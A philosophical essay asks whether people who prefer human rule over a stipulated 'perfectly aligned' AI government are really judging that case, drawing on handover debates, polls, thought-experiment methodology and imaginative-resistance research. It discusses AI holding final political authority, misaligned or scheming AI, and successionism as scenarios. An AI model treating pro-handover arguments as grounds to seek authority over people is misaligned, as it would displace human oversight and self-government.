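# Do People Who Imagine a Perfectly Aligned AI Government Accept That It Is Perfectly Aligned?

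## What are people asked to imagine, and why does it matter whether they do?

In a familiar thought experiment about artificial intelligence (AI), people compare two ways of governing. Under human rule, humans hold final political authority, though machines may advise them or carry out their decisions. Under the alternative, an AI holds that authority, governs better than any human government would, and will never change for the worse. Some people who hear this description still say they would prefer human rule. Their answer suggests that people value governing themselves for more than the results, but only if they were judging the AI as described and not a riskier one, closer to what they expect engineers to build.

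By late 2026, people were publicly arguing over handoverism, the idea of putting AI in charge. *Against Against Handover*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes handoverism from successionism, the belief that AIs should take over and kill humans or override their interests. Handoverists put human interests first and think AIs in positions of control might serve those interests well.

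In the essay's most concrete scenario, a constitutional amendment lets an AI run for president of the United States. The 2028 candidates are JD Vance, Marco Rubio, Gavin Newsom, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and "a perfectly-aligned Claude 10", an imagined successor to the Claude models made by the company Anthropic. Claude 10 cannot lie, wants nothing for itself, and consults wiser people where it falls short. It has thought-out views on when to follow its own conscience and when to defer to the public, and its policies are closer to the reader's own than any rival's. The essay's author asks whether the reader would vote for it, and concedes that the natural response is to "fight the hypothetical" by treating the story as a fable in which the machine turns out to be monstrous.

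President Claude is a mild case, since a president normally shares power with Congress and the courts. Rama's *Examining a Benevolent Dictator Artificial Intelligence (BDAI) Takeover Scenario* removes those limits. Its AI runs all three branches of government, has the common good as its only goal, can enforce any decision, and cannot harm humans. Rama set these conditions to put the dictator's good intentions beyond doubt, because human dictators have so often been called "benevolent" merely for announcing good intentions. But the four conditions don't make the AI good at governing or stop someone from reprogramming it later, so a reader can accept them all and still worry that it would blunder.

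### What "perfectly aligned" has to cover

Engineers train modern AI systems on large amounts of data and reward the outputs they like, rather than writing out the behaviour line by line, so a system may end up pursuing something other than what they intended. A system is aligned if it pursues the intended aims, and the research field that tries to achieve this is also called alignment. Alignment is hard to verify because a system can behave well in every test and differently in a situation the tests did not cover.

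The thought experiment removes this difficulty by stipulation: it declares a fact true and asks people to take it as given. A well-aligned AI ruler is an AI that holds final political authority and, by stipulation, pursues the right aims competently and permanently. Spelled out, that takes at least five claims:

- The AI has the right aims.
- It is competent enough to achieve them.
- It will stay that way.
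- There is proof of all this, which the people living under it can rely on.
- The values it serves are the values of the right people.

A person can accept some of these and not others. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for giving AIs most high-stakes decisions, but only after they meet conditions that include strong evidence that they are not scheming, stable preferences, great intelligence and a record of good decisions at lower stakes. Today's Claude does not meet the stability condition. Bentham's Bulldog roughly accepts its aims but not yet its competence, considering it too incoherent to be president while suspecting that a coherent Claude would generally make better decisions than most presidents.

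The phrase "permanently aligned" is ambiguous. Bentham's Bulldog would refuse any AI that locked in its present values, and wants one that revises its moral views through reflection, even if they end up far from current practice. Someone else may take the phrase to mean that the AI will keep the values people have now. Both could fully accept the stipulation and still imagine governments that the other would find appalling.

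The technical paper *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) notes that society would not trust a human policymaker with hidden motives and an unknown track record. Society has the same grounds to distrust an AI whose objective nobody can verify, since one bad action could outweigh all the benefits. The paper adds that nobody can vouch for such an agent in advance without understanding, independently of the agent, how its possible actions would affect society. It investigates a guarantee for "probably approximately aligned" policies, which come close to the ideal with high probability. This is weaker than the perfect alignment assumed in the thought experiment.

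An AI ruler could also be good without its citizens knowing it. Readers learn from a thought experiment's author that the AI is good, but citizens inside the story see only its record. Claude 10 is better than its rivals "in every measurable, empirical way", but a voter could not measure a well-hidden motive. So a person might fully accept that the AI is good and still object to living under a ruler whom nobody could check.

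The question of whose values the AI serves is the easiest to overlook. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, an essay critical of Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that the company and a nonprofit once convened around 1,000 Americans to help update the document that sets out Claude's values, but objects that the company alone decides whether and how to use such input. *All Watched Over* (2026), written by an AI safety researcher, raises a similar worry about an imagined "country of geniuses in a data center", which might be ruled by the AI or by the firm that owns the data center. The word "aligned" doesn't specify whose values the AI serves, so respondents decide for themselves. In the President Claude story, the candidate shares most of the reader's opinions, which makes the offer attractive but cannot be true for every voter at once.

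### Three people, one answer

Suppose that three people hear the full description and all say "I prefer human rule".

One of them is told that the AI is perfectly aligned but, perhaps without noticing, still allows for some chance that it is not. This person is therefore comparing human government with an AI that might be misaligned, and might well choose the AI if the doubt went away.

Some people cannot or will not imagine the case. Palladium's *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea* argues that no description of human values can be complete, because language captures only part of our concepts and our concepts capture only part of what could happen. A reader who is persuaded by this may conclude that "an AI with exactly the right values" describes nothing, much like "the largest whole number". Rama, before building the scenario, likewise calls benevolent dictatorship an oxymoron. Others could imagine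 the case but refuse to. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance, the difficulty or unwillingness that people who can otherwise imagine things show towards some claims, typically moral ones. When such people say "I prefer human rule", they are closer to declining the question than to answering it.

The last person accepts everything they are asked to imagine and still prefers human rule. Such a person usually thinks human rule has final value, meaning value for its own sake and not for its results. *Against Against Handover* takes the opposite view. It treats the state as a service provider, so if robot legislators supply order and coordination better than human ones, replacing the humans raises no deeper problem than replacing human refuse collectors. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, disagrees. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which gives Ball's personal views, allows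 that humans might "benefit tremendously" under machines that held them in high regard, but still rejects the end of human primacy. Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* reports that Ball gave a reason in a lecture that does not depend on the AI going wrong: humanity built society and civilisation, and that history justifies its continued control.

Pure examples are rare, though. *Automatic Authorities* (2024), a work of political philosophy, argues that value alignment is not enough to justify giving AI systems power, because the deeper question is whether they could ever exercise it legitimately and with proper authority. That objection seems to apply however good the results are assumed to be. But the paper's conclusion covers AIs "remotely similar" to existing systems, and it compares giving them power to giving it to a "benevolent but capricious" human dictator.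 A capricious ruler may change for the worse, so the comparison no longer assumes permanent alignment.

In November 2026, after press reports that people at Anthropic wanted to cede decisions to AI, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a post that NDTV Profit reproduces in *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. Advocates of autocracy, he wrote, have always promised better and faster decisions. "Even if this were true (which I doubt!)", people should never trade away legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Amodei doubts the premise in the parenthesis but accepts it for the sake of argument in the rest of the sentence. A survey respondent can also doubt a premise and still answer as if it were true.

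### Why a debunker needs to know who is speaking

A debunking argument concludes that a judgement is no evidence, because its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. For example, if a father would think his daughter's school the best in town whichever school she attended, his opinion is no evidence that it is the best. People have offered explanations of this kind for the preference for human rule. Woods (2022), in *Robophobia*, argued that we routinely prefer humans to robots that perform better on the roads and in courts, hospitals and the military, and called this a harmful bias. *Against Against Handover* traces the unease about AI government to a nationalist outlook, which holds that the point of leadership is to have one of your own in charge. If either explanation is right, people would favour human rulers even if human rule had no final value.

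The argument applies only to people who accept everything the case stipulates. If someone doubts part of it, that doubt already explains their answer, and anyone who thinks the doubt excessive should dispute it as a claim about AI. People who could not imagine the case have made no judgement of it to discount. Defenders of human rule also cannot cite doubters' answers as evidence that self-government is valuable for its own sake.

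Polls do not sort people this way. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked just over 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) reports that two thirds turned down a life like that of well-cared-for "pet dogs", and six in ten rejected even a benevolent superintelligence that prevents harm. Teslo reads the results as a rejection of "AI gone right".

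Some of the 59% who reject an AI-run world may be judging the case as described. But two months earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of people were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If both polls describe the same public, at most 27% are free of that concern, so at least 32 of the 59 points, more than half of the rejections, came from people who worry about extinction. They may have set that worry aside when answering, so this does not prove that they misjudged the case, but the doubters could be numerous enough to account for most of the result. Teslo's own explanation partly supports this reading. Teslo suggests that people sense these futures would take away the leverage they now have through their work and their place in institutions. That leverage is mainly useful against a ruler who might stop caring about them,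 which a well-aligned AI ruler never would.

### Choosing now and comparing worlds

In the same Blue Rose poll, 58% said that they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. That is close to the 59% who reject a world run by superintelligent AI, but the two questions ask people to judge different things. Pushing the button is a decision about AI now, with the companies that exist and odds that nobody knows, whereas judging the imagined world means taking it as described and already in place, without the dangers of getting there.

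People can disagree about whether to hand control to AI even if they agree about which future would be best. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the best future is one in which humans no longer make most high-stakes decisions, but would not hand those decisions to any current model. Someone else might prefer a human-governed world and still support AI control because the human governments actually available look worse. *Against Against Handover* gives one reason for supporting it. Once machines replace soldiers, whoever commands them can stage a coup, so the safest army may be one of AIs loyal to democracy, which is already a partial handover. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi knows of only one plan that avoids handing over control without being at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI in the first place. Someone could share that view of the available options however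 they ranked the finished worlds.

Claims about final value depend on comparing worlds, but people given the President Claude story are asked how they would vote. A voter in November 2028 should consider the chance that the glowing description of Claude 10 is false, while someone comparing the worlds must leave that chance out. The same person could therefore consistently vote against Claude 10 and judge the world it would govern to be the better one.

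## How can someone hear a stipulation and still judge a different case?

A person can repeat every detail of the President Claude story, sincerely agree to take it as given, and still answer according to what they expect real AI systems to do. Contamination is this influence of real-world beliefs on a judgement about a case where those beliefs are stipulated not to apply. It differs from imaginative resistance because the respondent willingly imagines a case, though not exactly the one in the story.

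Philosophers have argued about this most over the ticking-bomb case. Secret agents have captured a terrorist who planted a nuclear bomb in New York, and only torture will reveal its location in time to save a million people. May they torture him? Wright (2023), in *Thought Experiments in the Law*, objects that such cases require an unrealistic degree of certainty. Real agents might have the wrong man, the terrorist might lie, or his accomplices might have moved the bomb. Imagining a perfect AI ruler also requires certainty, and people can fail to supply it in several ways.

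### How doubts get in

The simplest way is to replace the stated certainty with one's own estimate. *Moral Thought-Experiments, Intuitions, and Heuristics* (Klampfer, 2018) quotes the philosopher David Luban, who listed about a dozen assumptions behind the ticking-bomb case and judged each somewhat improbable and all of them together "vanishingly unlikely". Similarly, someone might say they almost entirely accept every part of the AI ruler's description, giving a 99 per cent chance each to its good aims, competence and permanence. If they treat the three as independent, they give only about a 97 per cent chance to all of them together.

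Some people would say openly that they are judging a different case. The essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* imagines a philosopher asking someone whether to murder one innocent person when this is certain to save five. The person replies that humans run on "corrupted hardware", so "I can't occupy the epistemic state you want me to imagine". The person grants that the murder would be right in a society of AIs that power does not corrupt, but won't extend that answer to humans. The essay then calls this reply a dodge, because the universe is harsh enough that people can fairly be made to consider such situations. Someone could answer the AI government question in the same way, by saying that beings who could truly know an AI's motives should let it rule, but that humans could never know them. That may be a dodge too, but it shows which case the person has answered, which a yes-or-no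 survey answer doesn't.

Contamination can also come from details that the story leaves out, such as how President Claude would handle a late tax return or a boundary dispute between neighbours. According to the paper *Thought Experiments*, people answer "what if" questions by adjusting their existing picture of the world, which suggests that whatever they don't adjust stays as it was. So a reader who accepts that the AI governs well may still imagine its offices working like today's automated phone lines, with no explanations and nobody to appeal to. Wright points out that when people fill in a story differently, often without noticing, they are no longer discussing the same thought experiment. Two people might disagree about AI rule only because one imagined a wise adviser and the other a bad call centre.

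The wording of a stipulation can also mislead. In ordinary speech, "the train will arrive at nine" means that it probably will, and listeners are right to understand it that way. Someone told that an AI "will never change its aims" may likewise add "probably" out of habit, and still think they have accepted the story as it was meant.

Other people may apply a rule of thumb that they learned from real cases. Klampfer thinks that many moral intuitions work by attribute substitution. When people want to know whether something has a property that is hard to detect, they check for one that is easy to detect instead, usually without noticing the switch. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Dowding (2022), in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory*, recalls that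 virtually everyone called it wrong and, when challenged, cited danger to a child or psychological harm to the siblings, which the story had ruled out. On Klampfer's explanation, they had judged it wrong as soon as they recognised it as incest.

The rule "Never trust a ruler whom nobody can remove" could work the same way. It is a good rule for human rulers, who have often abused such power. The AI in the story has no wish to abuse its power, so the reason for the rule is gone, but a person may apply it anyway. Klampfer also suggests that when people are asked whether an arrangement would be just, they tend to consider whether those who gain from it deserve to. Someone asked about President Claude might therefore end up judging Anthropic.

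Finally, people asked only to compare worlds may have good reason to answer the practical question "should we do this?" instead. Klampfer notes that many writers have used the ticking-bomb case to argue for legalising torture, but torture being permissible once doesn't mean it should be legal. Legal torture would also require competent torturers and institutions to train them, neither of which is in the story. Similarly, someone may worry that if they say yes to a perfect AI ruler, others will count the answer as support for empowering actual AIs long before anyone can verify them. That is a sensible political reason to say no, but a person who says no for that reason isn't judging the world in the story.

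### How small a doubt is enough

A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Give each outcome a number for how good it would be:

- H is the value of human rule.
- A is the value of AI rule if the AI is aligned as described.
- M is the value of AI rule if the AI is in fact misaligned.
- h is any extra worth that the respondent places on human rule itself, apart from its results.
- p is the probability that the respondent actually gives to the stipulation, whatever they have agreed to suppose.

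A respondent who weighs the two versions of AI rule by their probabilities chooses AI rule when

pA + (1 − p)M > H + h.

Suppose that human rule is worth 60, aligned AI rule 90 and misaligned AI rule, a catastrophe, −1000. Suppose also that h is 0, so the respondent cares only about results. If they accept the stipulation, p is 1 and they choose the AI, by 90 to 60. Each percentage point of doubt lowers the expected value of AI rule by 10.9 points, a hundredth of the difference between 90 and −1000. The AI's lead is only 30 points, so they choose human rule once their doubt passes 30/1090, or about 2.8 per cent. The person who was 99 per cent sure of each of three claims has just under 3 per cent doubt, and so chooses human rule.

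| Doubt about the stipulation | Value of AI rule, allowing for the doubt | The person chooses human rule if h is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 30 |
| 1% | 79.1 | 19.1 |
| 2% | 68.2 | 8.2 |
| 3% | 57.3 | −2.7 |
| 5% | 35.5 | −24.5 |

If someone has no doubt, M drops out of the calculation and only an h above 30 can explain a choice of human rule. Such a person has a substantial commitment to keeping humans in charge, since they would give up 30 points' worth of better government for it. At 5 per cent doubt, the h required is negative, so even someone who would prefer to have an AI in charge, results aside, could choose human rule.

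The numbers are invented, and the threshold depends heavily on M. If misaligned rule were merely bad, at −100, the respondent could tolerate a doubt of almost 16 per cent. At −10,000, a doubt of 0.3 per cent would be too much. People who think a misaligned AI would kill everyone may well have something like −10,000 in mind. The formula also assumes that people weigh outcomes strictly by their probabilities. Anyone especially averse to catastrophe would reject the AI at an even smaller doubt.

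Some kinds of contamination don't work through p. Someone who pictures AI government as an endless phone queue has lowered A. If they imagine a government worth 55 instead of 90, they will choose human rule even if they don't doubt the AI's alignment or value human rule for its own sake. Someone following a rule of thumb may not be weighing anything.

### Telling doubt apart from value

Two people can choose human rule for different reasons. Ana accepts the stipulation completely and has an h of 40, so she scores AI rule at 90 and human rule at 100. Ben has an h of 0 and a doubt of 5 per cent, so he scores AI rule at 35.5 and human rule at 60. No one could tell from their answers that Ana values human rule for its own sake and Ben does not. With these numbers, a choice of human rule establishes only that h plus 1090 times the doubt is more than 30, and infinitely many combinations of h and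 doubt meet that condition.

More questions can help tell Ana and Ben apart. Blau, in *The Logic of Inference of Thought Experiments in Political Theory*, recommends changing the variables of a thought experiment one by one and looking for interactions between them. One could start by making the aligned AI better, raising A from 90 to 120. Ana would then choose the AI by 120 to 100, and Ben would choose it by 64 to 60, so this change alone would not tell them apart.

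Changing M shows which of them is allowing for misalignment. Suppose we add to the story that a misaligned AI would govern badly but without catastrophe, so that M rises from −1000 to 0. Ana isn't allowing for misalignment, so she still chooses human rule. Ben now values AI rule at 85.5 and switches to it. An interviewer could also find how good the aligned AI has to be before each person accepts AI rule. That threshold is 100 for Ana whatever M is, but for Ben it falls from about 116 to about 63 when M rises. The interviewer can work out Ben's doubt from the size of that fall, and then his h from the threshold.

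Someone with a doubt of more than a third would still refuse the AI when M is 0, even with no attachment to human rule. To identify such people, the story could make misaligned AI rule exactly as good as human rule. AI rule could then bring only gains, so anybody who believed the new detail and still refused would have to place some extra value on human rule. The story would need to say that even a misaligned AI would govern about as well as present governments do. It couldn't say that humans would switch off a misaligned AI and take over again, because people who can dismiss the AI whenever they like still hold final authority, and the story would then describe human rule with a very capable assistant.

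The third thing to vary is the stated assurance. Participants might read in one version that the engineers are confident, and in another that a proof has ruled out every error. If support for the AI rises as the assurance gets stronger, doubt was affecting their answers. If support doesn't rise, they may have had no doubt to begin with, or the stronger wording may have failed to convince them or even made them suspicious. A believability check, in which participants report how far they believed what they read, helps to distinguish these explanations.

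None of these variations separates Ana from someone who mechanically applies the rule "never trust a ruler whom nobody can remove". Neither of them responds to changes in M. A very high A might win Ana over but not the rule-follower. However, it would also fail to win over someone who valued human rule above any improvement in government. Telling that person apart from the rule-follower takes an argument about where the judgement comes from, not only a better survey.

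### Are judgements about such cases worth having?

All this effort to get an uncontaminated judgement is useful only if that judgement would be evidence of something, and Klampfer denies that intuitions about imaginary moral cases are even weak evidence. In Klampfer's view, they have brought hardly any controversial issue in moral philosophy closer to resolution. The imaginary cases also give so little detail that people have to rely on rules of thumb, even with plenty of time to think, in situations where those rules are likely to fail.

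When pollsters ask Americans whether torturing suspected terrorists can be justified, everyone treats the answers as opinions. Klampfer also asks why the answers should count as evidence of the moral truth when a philosopher puts the same content into a ticking-bomb story. This challenge applies directly to polls about AI. Adding the words "perfectly aligned" to the Blue Rose poll's question about a world run by superintelligent AI might produce a more relevant opinion, but someone would still have to explain why that opinion bears on whether human rule has final value.

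The usual defence is that stipulation works like the controls in an experiment, which hold every variable constant except one. Blau makes this comparison with the natural sciences, and Klampfer quotes a version from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. McMahan imagines two agents who make the same movements with the same bad results, but one intends those results and the other merely foresees them. If most people, from a variety of cultures, condemn only the one who intended the harm, that is some evidence that intentions matter. Two real historical events would differ in other ways too, and people would bring irrelevant associations to them.

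The case of the AI ruler depends on this defence more than most cases do. Actual governments differ both in who rules and in how well they rule, so a preference for one over another could always be a preference for its results. We need an imaginary case to stipulate that the AI's results are at least as good as a human government's, and then ask whether any reason to prefer human rule remains.

But *What Use Are Real-World Cases for Philosophers?* (2021) warns that when philosophers remove factors that might confuse a judgement, they may also remove "support factors", the conditions a cause needs to have its effect. A match doesn't light without oxygen, but an experimenter who pumped the air out of the room would be wrong to conclude that striking matches never lights them. Self-government might have support factors too. Perhaps it is valuable partly because people can make serious mistakes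 together and put them right. If so, a story in which government makes no serious mistakes might remove what gives self-government its value, and a person could sincerely choose the AI in that story without showing that self-government is worthless elsewhere.

*Fanciful Examples* (Stoner and Swartwood, 2017) defends the use of unusual cases but accepts a related limit from the philosopher Shelly Kagan: a factor can matter in one case and not in another. In one of Kagan's cases, Ludwig lets Sylvia drown because rescuing her would wreck his boat. In another, he runs her over because steering away would wreck it. Running her over seems worse, although in other pairs of cases killing seems no worse than letting die. This weakens the comparison in *Against Against Handover* between replacing human legislators and replacing human refuse collectors. Whether humans make the laws might matter even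 if it doesn't matter whether humans collect the rubbish.

Stoner and Swartwood ask whether people can form a definite belief about a case, whether they still hold that belief after some reflection, and whether it conflicts with the belief under test. They don't think a case's strangeness is ever the real problem. In their example, a huge alien with a snout lands on Earth and asks for the nearest library. Almost anyone can see that it would be wrong to kill and eat it to find out how it tastes, and so that human DNA can't be the only thing that gives a creature moral standing. But they distrust our reaction to Derek Parfit's man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He seems easy to imagine until we try to work out how he could schedule agony for next Tuesday while knowing that he will be the one to suffer it.

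The perfect AI ruler, like the alien, is easy to describe, but judging it means imagining a whole society, perhaps over generations. People may well form a definite belief about it, but whether they can endorse that belief depends on what produced it. If Ben noticed that a 5 per cent doubt was deciding his answer, he should withdraw that answer as a judgement of this case.

Dowding, who also defends imaginary cases, is more worried about fantastic ones. The more fantastic the story, the more it leaves unspecified, and the harder it is to know what people are reacting to. Dowding treats this as a separate problem from whether a judgement carries over to the real world. Taken at face value, the story of the siblings may describe nothing wrong, but that judgement doesn't carry over to real siblings, because contraception can fail and people reveal secrets.

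The sceptics and defenders disagree less on this point than they seem to. Henry Shue, a philosopher and critic of the ticking-bomb case, wrote in 1978 that "artificial cases make bad ethics". Stoner and Swartwood recount that by 2005 he had changed this to a warning against basing institutional preparations on imaginary cases, and they entirely agree with the revised version. In their view, the ticking-bomb case can refute the claim that torture is wrong in principle without exception, but it can't settle what an intelligence agency should do. Imagining an AI ruler could similarly test the claim that only results matter in government, without settling whether anyone should build one.

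In an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), *In Search of the Deep Structure of Morality*, the philosopher Frances Kamm says she has no considered judgement about a case until she can see it in her mind. She tells people to "situate yourself in the case" and consider its details closely before looking for a principle, then vary the details to avoid generalising too quickly. People answering a poll question don't have time to do this. Most would also draw the extra details from governments and computers they have known. Imagining the AI's rule more vividly could therefore make their judgement more considered but also more contaminated by that experience.

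Wright thinks people should usually start by "fighting the hypothetical", as law students learn not to do, unless they are in a classroom or court. Wright's reason is that people never learn from experience that they answered a thought experiment badly, as they do with bad decisions in life. They should look for any insight in the case only afterwards, at some distance. An interviewer could follow the same order, first asking people for every reason to think the AI would go wrong and how likely they consider it, and then asking which world would be better if none of it happened. Some people's doubts would still affect their last answer, but they would already have had a chance to state them separately.

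## Can a government be declared good by stipulation?

Someone who writes a story about an AI ruler can decide how many people go hungry under it, how often it makes mistakes and whether anyone ever reprograms it. A reader who doubts these details is judging a different story. The writer may also state that the AI "governs well" or has "the right aims", but those are verdicts on the details. Readers seem to accept an author's facts more readily than the author's verdicts, and philosophers disagree about why.

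### Stories that call a wrong act right

The philosopher David Hume noticed the difference in his essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Readers of ancient poetry can, with some effort, get used to princesses who fetch water and kings who cook their own meals. They can also go along with a poet's mistaken theories. When a poet describes vicious behaviour without condemning it, though, Hume may excuse the poet but can't enjoy the poem. Changing one's moral feelings takes "a very violent effort", and people who are sure of their standards won't make it to please a writer.

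The modern debate about imaginative resistance began in 1994 with articles by Richard Moran, who named the phenomenon, and Kendall Walton, both recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance*. Moran imagined a version of *Macbeth* with the same facts, in which Duncan's murder is unfortunate only because it disturbs Macbeth's sleep. Walton discussed a story whose author writes that Giselda "did the right thing" in killing her baby because "it was a girl". Readers can easily imagine that Giselda killed the baby, or that her neighbours approved, but they resist the claim that she was right and tend to treat it as only the narrator's opinion.

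Walton suspected that readers can't imagine a wrong act being right merely because an author says it is. Whether an act is right depends on other facts about it, and people can't make sense of that dependence working differently. The same goes for humour. If a character tells a feeble knock-knock joke and the author adds that it was hilarious, readers still find it feeble.

Brian Weatherson's *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility* (2004) turns this into a general principle. Some claims can be true only because more basic facts make them true. Under Weatherson's principle, which Liao and Gendler set out in *The Problem of Imaginative Resistance*, such a claim is true in a story that covers those basic facts only if some of them make it true. In Weatherson's example, Jack and Jill stand arguing in the fast lane of a motorway, Craig shoots them because they are holding up the traffic, and the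 author concludes that Craig did the right thing. Nothing about the traffic jam makes the shooting right, so the author can't make it right by saying so. The principle also applies outside morality. An author who describes an object exactly like an ordinary knife can't turn it into a television by calling it one.

Gendler (2000), in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance*, argued instead that readers could imagine these things but won't. She wrote a story in which twelve both is and isn't the sum of five and seven, and reasoned that if readers can follow it, impossibility alone can't explain why they resist the Giselda example. In her view, they resist because they suspect the author wants them to adopt the same outlook on the real world. Gendler later accepted, roughly for Weatherson's reasons, that the standard examples involve an impossibility, but she still traced the resistance to unwillingness.

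Someone who hears that an AI "governs well" could resist the claim for either of two reasons. One person may read the story and conclude that it offers only good results, which they don't think are enough to make rule by an unelected machine good government. Another may never judge the case because they fear that considering it would lead them to admire such governments.

The writer can still persuade readers by adding facts. Kathleen Stock pointed out that the sentence about Giselda starts to make sense if all the girls in her town face atrocious lives in slavery. Similarly, more people might call AI rule right if the story included human governments about to start a nuclear war. But they would be agreeing because of the threat of war, so the writer would not learn whether they value self-government in ordinary times.

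Readers may also balk at the word "well" without finding AI rule plainly wicked. Anna Mahtani argued that readers also resist when an author announces that a morally ambiguous act was right, even if they had no firm view against it. Many people may likewise be unsure whether AI government would be good, and may not think the storyteller can settle that for them.

### Supposing and imagining

People can suppose almost anything. A mathematician supposes there is a largest prime in order to prove there isn't one. In the same way, a reader can suppose that Giselda did the right thing and infer that nobody should punish her, without seeing anything right about what she did. Gendler places imagination between belief and supposition. People can imagine what they know to be false, but imagining takes a kind of engaged participation that supposing does not. Moran similarly distinguished working out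 what would follow if a claim were true from trying on the point of view of someone who holds it.

Suppose an interviewer words the question as "Assume that rule by this AI is better than human rule, all things considered. Which is better?" Anyone who follows the instruction will answer "the AI", which only repeats the assumption, and anyone who answers "human rule" has rejected it. Someone could accept the assumption and still prefer human rule, as a smoker may prefer to keep smoking while agreeing that it would be better to stop. But that preference would be no evidence that human rule is better, since the person has already granted that it isn't.

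So a question meant to find out whether human rule has final value can't stipulate that the AI government is good overall. It has to tell respondents what life under the AI is like and let them judge it. Respondents then have to imagine that life, which can contaminate their answers.

### What experiments have found

Some philosophers doubt that imaginative resistance exists outside the short, odd stories that philosophers write. Liao, Strohminger and Sripada (2014) tested this in *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance* by giving 30 people two stories in which a mother reluctantly hands over her newborn daughter for sacrifice. The first, which they introduced as part of a police drama, is set in Texas in 2010. Everything is dark, and a preacher announces that the youngest girl must die to bring back the light. In the second, an Aztec creation myth, a high priest announces that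 the youngest girl must die to renew the sun.

Participants rated their agreement that the mother did the right thing in the world of the story, from 1 to 7. Agreement averaged 3.03 for the police drama and 4.17 for the myth. They were about equally confident that the mother *believed* she was doing right (5.60 and 5.93), so they weren't confusing her opinion with the truth. Liao and colleagues conclude that resistance is real but depends heavily on genre, because readers expect different moral rules in a myth.

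Weatherson's principle suggests another explanation. Readers of a myth may assume that the gods exist and that the sacrifice will bring back the sun, which would give the Aztec mother a reason that the Texan mother lacks. In that case, the genre changed the facts of the story, and the moral judgement changed as a result. Even so, 4.17 is barely above the midpoint of the scale, so the myth hardly made infanticide acceptable.

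In Liao and colleagues' other study, students read a story styled as a Greek myth. Hippolytos tricks Larisa into eating a mint leaf that binds her to him forever, and Zeus declares this just. The less students agreed with Zeus, the harder they found it to accept the trick as right in the story (a correlation of 0.50) or to imagine that it was (0.39). Among the 33 students who also rated their knowledge of Greek mythology, those who rated it higher found both easier (0.52 and 0.54). Liao and colleagues suggest that these students were more willing to accept a world in which a god's command makes an act right. If genre has the same effect in politics, the same AI ruler might seem better in a science-fiction novel than in an opinion poll.

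*The Content-Dependence of Imaginative Resistance*, by Kim, Kneer and Stuart, reports a larger experiment that varied the kind of claim separately from how strange it was. Each of 845 people in the United States read one short scenario. Half of the scenarios contained an unlikely factual claim, and the other half contained an unlikely verdict about morality, humour or beauty. In one, the only surviving work of Picasso's greatest student is a canvas painted entirely in the yellow of the McDonald's arches. Depending on the version, the painting is anything from "somewhat beautiful" to one of the most beautiful ever made.

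People then rated, again from 1 to 7, how far they disagreed that the claim was true in the story. Verdicts averaged 4.48 and factual claims 2.89. The gap was much smaller when they rated how hard the claim was to imagine, at 4.56 to 3.95. Claims were hard to imagine mainly because they were weird, meaning that people found them unusual, surprising and unlike our world. Weirdness explained 27 per cent of the variation in difficulty, and whether the claim was a verdict explained only another 1.9 per cent. For ratings of truth in the story, weirdness explained 6.1 per cent of the variation and the kind of claim explained another 13.2 per cent.

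None of these scenarios was about government, but the pattern may carry over to the AI ruler. A country run by a machine is weird whether or not it is morally good, so people who find it hard to picture may have no moral objection to it. Others may picture it easily and still deny that it is well governed. An interviewer could therefore ask people separately whether they can imagine the AI's country, whether the AI in the story ever makes mistakes, and whether the country in the story has a good government. Ben, who doubted the AI in the earlier example, would hesitate over the question about mistakes. Ana, who accepted everything about the AI but valued human rule for its own sake, might hesitate only over the question about good government.

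People also differ in how strongly they resist morally strange stories of any kind. *Measuring the unimaginable* (Black and Barnes, 2017) presents a questionnaire that measures this tendency. Scores on it helped predict how easily people imagined scenarios that provoke resistance, even after controlling for gender and political orientation. A pollster could add the questionnaire to a survey about AI rule to see whether the people who reject the AI are mostly those who resist such stories in general.

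### Facts and verdicts in the description of the AI

Quiggin (2003), in *Philosophical fictions*, connects imaginative resistance to thought experiments against consequentialism, the view that only results make acts right or wrong. In many of these, readers have to imagine that an act has good consequences when they know it has bad ones in reality. Readers of stories about a perfect AI ruler have to do something similar, since most people expect unchecked power to end badly. A reader who objects could be disputing the facts ("it wouldn't stay good") or the verdict ("even if it did, this isn't good government"). Going through the description one phrase at a time helps to show which of these the reader disputes.

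| Phrase | Kind of claim | A factual version |
|---|---|---|
| "It makes no errors" | Fact, once its aims are fixed | It makes no mistakes of fact or calculation |
| "It will never change for the worse" | Partly a verdict | Its aims stay as they are |
| "There is proof of this" | Fact | Any citizen can check the proof |
| "It has the right aims" | Verdict | It pursues the aims on a stated list |
| "It serves the right people" | Verdict | It gives equal weight to everyone it governs |
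| "It governs well" | Verdict | Its citizens live longer, suffer less crime, and so on |

When someone can't believe that the AI makes no errors, their disbelief is contamination. The only complication is that "error" can include a judgment about whether the AI should govern. Someone who thinks it would be a mistake for any machine to rule might say that the AI makes an error every day it stays in power. Specifying "no mistakes of fact or calculation" rules out that reading.

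"It governs well" is different because it is a verdict on the facts. Suppose someone thinks that good government requires both good results and people making the decisions themselves. They can imagine every detail of the AI's country, believe every figure about it, and still conclude that it has only the good results. Like readers of the example of Craig and the traffic jam, they have checked the verdict against the facts and found that it doesn't follow, which is not a failure of imagination.

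Pollsters can build a value judgment into a question without meaning to. The Blue Rose poll, for example, asked about a benevolent superintelligence that prevents harm. A respondent who counts the loss of self-government as a harm could think that such an AI causes a harm it supposedly prevents. That respondent would be rejecting the description for a reason unrelated to doubts about AI safety.

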